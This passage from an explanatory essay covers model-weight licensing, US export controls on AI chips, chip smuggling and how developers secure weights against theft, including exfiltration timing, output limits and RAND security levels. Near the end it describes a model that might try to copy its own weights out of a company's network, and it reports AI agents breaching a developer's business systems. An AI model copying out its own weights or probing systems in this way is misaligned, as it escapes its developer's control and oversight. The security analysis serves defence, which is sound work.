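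In both cases the developer had chosen whom to trust and had set terms. Mistral could apparently trace its leak to a customer, which at least gave it somebody to hold responsible. But neither company got its weights back, and a leak like Mistral's can start with a single employee of a licensee that has every intention of keeping to the contract. (Theft by intruders or by a developer's own staff calls for other defences.)

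### Who may use a hosted model, and for what

A developer that keeps its weights can refuse to serve people. OpenAI began blocking access from China in July 2024, but Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's own service, in data centres outside China. As a licensee with its own copy of the models and its own customers, Microsoft did not have to follow OpenAI's policy, at least under the two companies' agreement.

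Anthropic, which already excluded users in China, went further in September 2025 and excluded companies under Chinese control wherever they operate. The exclusion includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country Anthropic does not serve, so a Singapore subsidiary that is 60 per cent owned by a Chinese company cannot become a customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason, while The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company's broader phrase "legal, regulatory, and security risks".

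How well such a ban works depends on how well the developer can identify its customers. Anthropic can close an account it sold to the wrong person, whereas Zilog could not take back the chips it had sold to NEC. But Anthropic has found Chinese developers using Claude in bulk through resellers and false accounts.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also forbid customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models. Anthropic applied its rule to OpenAI in August 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarks and safety tests.

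These rules are hard to define. Anthropic describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method" when a company applies it to its own models, and Fortune (2026) questions where improper copying ends and standard practice begins. Open-weight licences raise the same difficulty. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to a mailing list about open-source licences, Duan (2025) asked whether a person who used Kimi K2 only to clean a dataset, and then trained a different model on it, would have to display Kimi's name. The licence was unclear on this point. Meta's early Llama licences banned using the models' answers to improve other language models, but in July 2024 Meta replaced the ban with the naming rule.

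### What law stands behind the terms

Three bodies of law could support these restrictions, and each has a gap.

Contract law is the most straightforward way to enforce a model's licence. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings, although copyright did not protect the listings. A developer can probably enforce its terms in the same way against a customer who accepted them. But the court observed that the licence would not bind somebody who found the disc in the street, and somebody who downloaded LLaMA from 4chan without accepting Meta's licence is in much the same position.

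Trade secret law can apply to people who never signed an agreement, if they knew or should have known that somebody had obtained the secret improperly. It suits the weights of a closed model such as Claude, but the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep them secret, and the protection ends once they are generally known. A developer that publishes its weights loses this protection immediately, and one whose weights leak may lose it within days. American law also allows anyone to reverse-engineer a product they have acquired lawfully, which is how Zilog's competitors were able to study the Z80.

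Copyright would be the strongest basis, because it binds everyone. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another American appeals court held that a person who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence can be infringing copyright as well as breaching a contract. K3's licence is written as a permission, so anyone who ignores its conditions has no permission to copy the weights, if Moonshot owns a copyright in them. If it does not, a person who got the file from a third party may not need permission at all.

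It is doubtful that copyright protects model weights. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), which concerned a picture made by a computer. A program adjusts a model's weights automatically during training, so nobody chooses the individual numbers. A developer could argue that the weights express the creative choices its engineers made in selecting the data and designing the training. That argument seems weaker than Intel's was for its microcode, which engineers wrote step by step. Copyright covers the code that developers release with a model, but a user can often run the weights with somebody else's code.

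No court appears to have decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights. Two European rulings in November 2025 addressed a different question, whether weights infringe other people's copyright. The High Court in London found that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, while a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics.

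Terms that restrict how customers use a model's answers have an even weaker legal basis. Developers generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, so they can hardly claim copyright in them later. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had collected users' public posts in bulk. The judge reasoned that X was using its terms to create a private copyright in material it did not own. A customer accused of distillation could make the same argument. A developer could cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which an appeals court held that automatically collecting a huge number of insurance quotes could amount to taking a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

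A February 2025 ruling involved facts closer to distillation. A judge in Delaware found that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on summaries from its competitor Thomson Reuters. Human editors had written those summaries, though, so the decision may not help a developer whose model generates its answers automatically.

Weights have no equivalent of the 1984 law that protects chip layouts. Even with one, a developer would still have to find the copies.

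### The licensor's remaining leverage

A licence for model weights can do several of the things the Z80's licences did. It can reassure customers that the product will outlive its maker, and open weights do this better than any second source because nobody can take them away. It can bring in other companies' data centres when the developer has too few machines. It can also give the developer a head start, although Moonshot's head start with K3 was eleven days, much shorter than the months Zilog needed to build a fab.

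Moonshot cannot limit the number of copies of K3. A shortage of fabs limited copying of the Z80, but K3 requires scarce machines only to run, not to copy. Moonshot's terms are therefore most effective against large hosts, which advertise the models they sell, are easy to find and have revenue to share. The terms do little about a private group that has enough chips to run K3 and wants to avoid notice, or about a company in a country whose courts would not help Moonshot.

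Large hosts also have a commercial reason to comply, apart from any threat of legal action. Together AI, an American hosting company, has an agreement with Moonshot covering K3 and future open-weight models. A host that refused to pay could keep K3 indefinitely, but it would risk losing Moonshot's help with the next release, which matters because customers soon move to newer models.

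## 2022–2026: Export controls on AI chips and model weights

A group that ignores a model's licence still needs AI chips to run the model, and since October 2022 the US government has tried to limit who can get those chips. It also tried once to control the weights themselves, with a rule it issued in January 2025 and dropped four months later without enforcing it.

### The first chip controls

The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department. According to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau began in October 2022 to require a licence for sending China advanced AI chips, computers that contained them, or certain machines for making them. It wanted to stop foreign military and intelligence services from modelling weapons and developing advanced AI.

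The rules identify a controlled chip mainly by its speed. A chip's "total processing performance" is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. By January 2025 the main limit was 4,800, which a chip reaches if it performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. A slower chip could also need a licence if its performance was high enough relative to its area, presumably to stop buyers getting round the limit with larger numbers of smaller chips.

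In October 2023 the Bureau extended the controls to more countries. It also applied them to any company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or with a parent company there, wherever the company operated. This meant a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Singapore. In December 2024 the Bureau added the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and more chipmaking machines and design software.

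### The attempt to control weights

The AI diffusion rule came out a week before President Biden left office. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Companies from eighteen allied countries could mostly have avoided the requirement at home by certifying that they met certain conditions. Most other countries would have had a quota, measured in total processing performance, and China would have stayed under the existing restrictions.

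The rule also created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total. Ten thousand H200s, each capable of about a thousand trillion operations a second and doing useful work 40 per cent of the time, would need nine or ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and the Bureau intended to refuse nearly every application for export to countries that were not allies. Companies from allied countries could still store weights in most of the world if they met security requirements. The rule would also have covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

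The rule exempted open weights and hosted access. The Bureau knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and thought that for the time being the benefits of open weights to small businesses and independent researchers outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. Every strong open release would therefore have reduced what the rule covered. At most, the rule could have protected the lead closed models had over open ones.

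The Bureau chose 10²⁶ because developers had already stored smaller models all over the world, so controlling those would achieve nothing. Above that level, it planned to be much stricter with weights than with chips. A quota made sense for chips, because a country that imported a few thousand would still have too few to train a frontier model, but it couldn't work for weights, because anyone with one copy can make more. The Bureau gave the example of a terrorist group, which could use a model permanently once it obtained the weights.

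Industry objected to the rule as a whole. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association complained in *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025) that the government had not formally consulted chip companies and had relied on inaccurate data. The association also rejected the Bureau's assurance that the rule would not affect the vast majority of AI technology. Its members stood to lose sales, but foreign governments protested as well.

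Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule, and the official in charge of the Bureau told its staff not to enforce it. Classification 4E091 stayed in the regulations until the Bureau formally removed it in November 2026.

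### What the threshold would have missed

Anthropic has since published information that can be used to test the threshold. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later confirmed that this figure includes training after the first stage, according to the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). 4E091 also counted that training, so the figure can be compared with the threshold.

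If the rule had remained in force, Anthropic could have exported the weights of most of its 2026 models without a 4E091 licence. The rule might still have covered the largest ones, since, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN, "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have exceeded the threshold. But the rule was meant for frontier models, and it would have missed at least some of the models that were advancing the frontier.

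The Bureau used computing as a proxy for a model's ability. It noted a consensus that more computing gives better performance "given a fixed model architecture", but developers kept improving their architectures and training methods. If these improvements cut the operations needed for a given ability by two thirds every year (an invented rate), an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and the Bureau would have to cut its threshold to a ninth to keep covering it.

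The Bureau said it would consider better measures if they appeared. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using it to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan thinks it is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it ignores the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. An export official would also have to rely largely on the developer's own records, whichever of the two measures the law used.

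### Why the controls fall on chips

Customs officers can count and seize chips, which makes them easier to control than files of model weights. Few companies are involved in producing the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea have the fabs to make them, and the lithography machines those fabs use to project a mask's pattern onto the wafer come from the Dutch company ASML. By contrast, hundreds of employees at a developer and its cloud partners may work with systems that hold a model's weights.

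Chip controls raise the cost of both training and running a model, so they can affect people who copied a model without permission as well as those who trained their own. But they hinder a copier only if the copier needs many chips and cannot get them some other way.

### Licensed sales to China

The Bureau used to refuse nearly all applications to sell China chips as fast as the H200. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this policy with case-by-case review. Loveless, in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, gives the upper limits as a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The performance limit is more than four times the level at which a chip needs a licence. The US government also takes a 25 per cent cut.

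Under the conditions in the Federal Register, an exporter must show that the sales will not use up fab capacity needed for American orders, and the buyer must screen remote users. Shipments of any product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

That last condition limits China's share of the chips more than it limits China's computing power. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 500,000 in China. Working together at the same 40 per cent efficiency, those chips would carry out 10²⁶ operations in about six days. No developer would have all of them in one place, but a company with a tenth of them could do the same in two months.

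### Rented computing

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent one in another country. It sent its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and downloaded the trained model's weights. No chip entered China, so controls on shipments did not apply.

The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre they know will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

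Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. At 40 per cent efficiency, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about a year to perform 10²⁵. The rule is thus much tighter than 4E091 was, though it may still allow enough computing to train a useful model if training methods keep improving.

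Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese developer might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected companies. That would be awkward for training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work better for running a finished model, since each site could serve its own users.

The same rule requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to persuade a fab that a new chip is not a restricted AI chip. Existing data centres with large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to judge the rule's effect.

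In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau says the rule treats remote access more like physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

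On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with the export controls. His admission has some credibility because it was against his company's interest. His account of what Nvidia knew is less reliable, since Nvidia could face penalties if it had knowingly supplied smugglers.

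Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out computing power. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) sets out the case against it, drawing partly on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after the Bureau extended its controls to Chinese-owned companies worldwide, a newly incorporated Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

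Megaspeed had no customers at the time and no experience of running data centres. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Yet it secured the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers did not need a licence to ship the chips to Megaspeed because it was officially a Singaporean company.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, about nineteen months after certifying it. Other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. McGuire thinks one of them may have been Aivres, an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on a US list of restricted companies, but the export controls do not prohibit selling chips to a Chinese company's affiliate in the United States.

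In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. He wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia has developed software to help detect diverted chips and appointed a chief compliance officer.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that reached China. Senators pressed Huang for the number that went to Megaspeed but did not get it. A few thousand smuggled chips would be a nuisance to the US government, while several hundred thousand would mean that the controls had largely failed. A count should also separate chips smuggled into China from chips that stayed in South-East Asia for Chinese customers to rent, because renting them was often legal.

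### The case for tighter controls, and the case against them

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, treats Megaspeed as a failure of enforcement. On this view, Chinese companies got their chips through particular gaps that the government can close. The November rule dealt with rentals and several of the countries smugglers had used, although the Aivres gap remains. McGuire expects Congress to pass three further measures by the end of 2026. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China for at least eighteen months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban the export of a whole class of ASML's lithography machines to China.

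The scale of what a smuggler needs also makes the controls easier to enforce. A few samples were enough to copy the Z80, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, a building, a large power supply and financing, all of which investigators can look for. Megaspeed escaped attention for a long time, but it left records of its owners, customers and suppliers.

Huang's main argument against tight controls is that the United States is best served "when the world’s AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He argues that if other countries cannot buy American chips, they will buy or develop others, and the United States will lose both sales and influence. The Semiconductor Industry Association had made a similar argument against the diffusion rule. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall, urged Congress to keep new chip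 controls out of its annual defence bill to avoid harming the industry. All three arguments support selling more chips, which Nvidia and the association's members want to do, but they could still be right, since East Germany's experience suggests that an embargo can give local manufacturers a protected market.

Kaplan's figures raise a more serious difficulty. backslashN points out that many plans for controlling AI assume that only large, easily monitored groups of chips can train dangerous models. If frontier models need fewer operations than regulators thought, smaller groups of chips may be enough, and these are easier to smuggle or hide. Kaplan nevertheless calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers also use it to test ideas and serve customers, so a company with a tenth of its competitor's chips is at a disadvantage even if it can complete the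 final training run.

The controls did not keep China from producing strong models. Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which American cloud providers wanted to sell. But after launching it, the company had to stop accepting new customers because it lacked computing power. The controls may not have caused that shortage, since American developers run short of capacity too. The controls have probably made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but nobody can estimate by how much until someone counts the diverted chips.

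### How the controls compare with CoCom

| | CoCom in the 1980s | US controls in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | Many microelectronic products, chipmaking equipment and computers | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and large-scale rental of AI chips |
| Who has to cooperate | Japan and nearly all of NATO, each under its own laws | A few chip and equipment makers, and many resellers and data centres |
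| What the other side can make | A Z80 copy after four years, and later chips at several times the world price | Strong AI models, but not enough advanced chips |
| Treatment of older products | Members gradually removed them from the list | The Bureau licenses some sales |

CoCom could not keep the Z80's design from the Soviet bloc, but it restricted exports of the equipment needed to manufacture the chip. The United States likewise allows the export of open weights while restricting exports of the AI chips needed to use them.

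The United States relies less on its allies' agreement than it did under CoCom, because it claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology. It still needs its allies' help, particularly with lithography machines. The greater weakness is further down the supply chain. Only a few places can make advanced AI chips, but once the chips are in a server, they may pass through several resellers before reaching a data centre, and each reseller has to ask who the real customer is.

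China has a far larger home market than East Germany had, so it is much better placed to replace what it cannot import, but it is not yet self-sufficient. According to McGuire, the November rule restored restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. They would have little need to do that if Chinese fabs could supply enough chips. The proposed ban on ASML's machines would also make little sense if Chinese fabs could manage without them.

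The purpose of the American controls has varied. In 2022 the Bureau wanted to deny foreign militaries the ability to develop advanced AI. The diffusion rule was partly meant to delay the spread of model weights, so that governments and developers had time to understand each generation of models and prepare safeguards. An eighteen-month ban on Blackwell chips would also impose a delay, as would licensing the H200 while withholding its successors. CoCom did much the same when it released 8-bit computers and held back more powerful ones. Sales of the H200 could also put pressure on Chinese chipmakers, as CoCom's release of 16-bit chips did on East Germany's, unless the Chinese government discourages its companies from buying American chips.

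## 2023–2026: Protecting weights that cost almost nothing to copy

Export controls on chips make a model harder to train and run, but they do not make its weights harder to copy. Preventing copying is up to the developer and any cloud company that hosts the model.

### Thirteen minutes or ninety-three days

Engineers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which for this purpose means its number of weights. If a model has *P* parameters and each takes up *b* bytes, a connection that carries *R* bits a second can move the whole file in:

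*time in seconds* = 8 × *P* × *b* / *R*

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At one megabit per second, the same file takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Speed of the connection | One terabyte | Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
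| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 35 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 144 days |

Either model would fit on a portable drive, and every copy is as good as the original for making more. If each holder of the one-terabyte file passed it to one new person every 13 minutes, the number of copies would double each round and exceed a million after twenty rounds, in under four and a half hours. Few people have connections that fast, so a real leak would spread more slowly, but it would not need a factory.

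Dataquest estimated that NEC didn't ship its millionth Z80 until 1981, its fourth year of sales. Even after NEC had dealt with the traps, every chip needed fresh silicon and a place on a production line. In 1983, its last full year without a licence, NEC shipped about 20,000 a day. Doubling that would have required roughly twice the fab capacity or a much better yield.

A thief who has a model's weights faces no such limit. The main remaining expense is running them.

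### What the holder of stolen weights still needs

Someone who steals a closed model's weights needs both machines and suitable code to run them. Kimi K3 gives an idea of the hardware. Its weights need the memory of twelve Nvidia H200 chips. H200 servers normally contain eight, so the practical minimum is two servers, or sixteen chips, which leaves nearly 700 gigabytes for conversations in progress.

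Prices change with supply, but if an H200 costs $35,000 to buy or $3 an hour to rent, sixteen would cost $560,000 to buy, excluding the rest of the servers. Renting them would cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 for a year of continuous use. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the chips to run a stolen one would cost well under one per cent of that. Sixteen H200s are also about a fiftieth of the threshold for the American rule on rented computing.

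Stealing a model to save on usage fees would often make no sense. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, the $48 that covers an hour's rent on the machines would buy 3.2 million tokens. Ignoring Moonshot's charge for input, the machines would have to produce nearly 900 tokens a second, all day, to match that price, which is about eighteen simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second. A thief is more likely to want what paying customers cannot get, such as a model without safeguards or monitoring, or one that its developer has not released.

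Running a stolen model on a large scale is much more expensive. A thousand of these two-server installations would need 16,000 chips, at a cost of $560 million. Chip controls could therefore hinder a government that wanted to use a stolen model across its economy, but they would hardly affect a small group that needed one working copy.

A stolen model also goes out of date within months, and its weights do not include the training data, the training code or the results of failed experiments. A follow-up RAND report covers this know-how, which it calls "algorithmic insights". A developer can keep its weights in a few secure places, but its insights are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

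Engineers who copied a chip had to make masks and get a fab working, which gave them some practice for the next one. A thief who copies a file learns nothing about training, but whoever holds the stolen weights can train them further for a particular purpose, which costs much less than starting from scratch.

A stolen model might also supply some of the missing skill. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) considers a model that could do all the work of any of the company's AI research teams at a similar cost. With enough computing power, someone who stole it might quickly develop much more capable models. If a model only speeds up research, Google expects much of the benefit to come from combining it with a company's own tools and working methods, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief.

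### Fewer people, slower exits and encrypted chips

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study, and they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk but disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others considered a limit that low unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

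The number of people with access matters even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak that year is 39 per cent with 500 people and 3 per cent with 30. RAND thought developers could avoid much of the inconvenience of restricting access, because most staff need only to use a model or run experiments on it, which they can do through software that never gives them the file.

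Developers can also limit how much data leaves the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than that by any method, which is one per cent of a one-terabyte model file.

But a limit on outgoing data also restricts the answers sent to customers. If a token takes about four bytes, a one-megabit limit allows roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for some 600 conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A large provider serves far more people. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and no great burden on legitimate users, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

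*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests reducing the burden by compressing a model's answers. If a provider could shrink them to a tenth of their size, the same megabit would carry ten times as many conversations. Compression would help a thief much less, because weights generally don't compress as well as ordinary language. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which would ask it short questions, receive answers of a few bits, and write the full text for the customer.

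A slow transfer gives the developer time to notice. If its security team has a 5 per cent chance each day of detecting a theft in progress, a thief who needs 13 minutes will almost certainly finish, but one who needs 93 days has less than a one per cent chance. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's output for signs of theft, which is meant to make secret copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

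Zilog's traps also delayed copiers, but engineers who ran into one kept everything they had already worked out. If a developer stops a theft of model weights halfway, the thief has only half a file, which is of little use.

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware, where the machine's own operators cannot read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although it was not ready for full-scale use in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still found gaps in commercial AI chips. It warned that new security features take years to develop, so AI companies need to involve chip makers early.

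Every company that hosts a model has to apply these defences equally well, because a thief needs only one copy.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should keep out. It also suggested measures for each level, and each one includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | What it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, login with more than a password |
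| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

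RAND's definitions are probabilistic. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most of the operations in its category, and an SL5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts mostly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more and more at the higher levels.

RAND did not intend the measures as a certification scheme, and a developer might achieve the same protection in other ways. But being strong in one area does not make up for a weakness elsewhere. For example, a company with excellent network security could still lose its weights through a forgotten second copy.

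### What developers say about their own security

Google and Anthropic use RAND's levels in their safety policies, mostly to recommend what the whole industry should do. The capabilities in the table are approximate matches, since the companies define them differently.

| What the model can do | Google's recommendation | Anthropic's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited resources cause severe harm with chemical or biological weapons | SL2+ | Protection against opportunistic theft |
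| Greatly accelerate AI research | SL3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 |

SL2+, Google's own addition, is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google considers this enough for the weapons risk because the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. That reasoning is weaker if someone more capable steals the weights and publishes them.

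In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing "ASL-3" safeguards against misuse and theft. The company expects to keep meeting its recommendation in the first row. It does not promise to reach SL4, but it has committed to research projects on defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, and announced in April 2026 that it had launched them.

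Google describes its security as state of the art and says it may often exceed the recommended levels. It also allows itself to accept weaker security if other companies protect similar models no better, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

These policies set goals and describe measures but do not certify that either company has reached a particular RAND level. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own computers and laptops, though this was becoming less common. A company that kept weights this way would fall short of the measures RAND suggests for SL2.

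### What thieves and intruders have taken

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device connected to the back of a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October and that the device held encrypted content. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), officials believe the device was meant to record sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

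If the accusation is true, the target was know-how. A recorder might capture executives discussing which research had worked and what the company planned to train next, but it could not copy a terabyte of model weights.

Later that month, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how they got in through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said the agents had not reached its weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

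The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting security flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. The incident is some evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights apart from its office systems, but weaker evidence that the weights are safe, because it is unclear how hard Cathedral tried to reach them.

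Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. That is a quick response for office data, but it could easily be too late for a one-terabyte model on a fast connection, so a developer that relies on detection also needs to limit how fast data can leave.

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account. While still at Google, he secretly founded an AI company in China and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He was arrested in March 2024, 22 months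 after the uploads began.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. In August, a judge acquitted him of the espionage charges but upheld the trade secret conviction, which he is appealing. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding had still taken a great deal of material from a company with one of the industry's strongest security teams. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities connected with a Chinese investment firm.

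Limits on outgoing data would not have stopped him. At one megabit per second, a trillion-parameter model would take three months to send, but his 2,000 pages, perhaps six megabytes as plain text, would take 48 seconds.

None of these cases involved weights, unlike the earlier leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models. Some thefts of weights may not have been disclosed. RAND noted that the most capable attackers usually go undetected for years, and several national security experts told it that most major state operations they knew of had never become public.

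### Can a developer keep out a determined state?

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Its experts disagreed widely about whether security measures could stop the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operations. The pessimists can point to many successful attacks on organisations that had invested heavily in security, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft.

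The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is more optimistic. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to make the switch within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first draft of its standard with advice from security staff at AI companies and former government officials. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

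Their design puts the developer's research on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, smaller enclaves hold the weights and run only code the company has tested and approved. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent the theft of a model even if every other defence fails. Staff cannot enter the most sensitive areas alone, and the facilities follow the US government's rules for its own secret information.

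Unlike a Z80, an AI model that works on a company's computers might try to copy itself by sending its weights elsewhere, so the draft also counts the model as a possible insider.

The restrictions would change how companies do research. Developers sometimes train one model across several sites, which have to exchange updates. Exchanging a terabyte of updates a day would take about 93 megabits a second, far more than a one-megabit limit would allow. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying the updates between sites on encrypted drives, but acknowledge that training across several sites might become impractical.

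They also do not know whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without the government's help, whether it can reliably spot harmful material in the data it brings in, or whether any long-distance connection would be safe from a capable state. So it is too early to say that their design would work.

An isolated network suits a model that a company uses only for its own research. The draft assumes that such use will become more valuable than selling access to customers. A model that serves the public has to send its answers over the internet, and RAND did not think existing commercial products and practices could protect any internet-connected system from a determined state. The most secure arrangement may therefore be available only for models that earn no money from customers.

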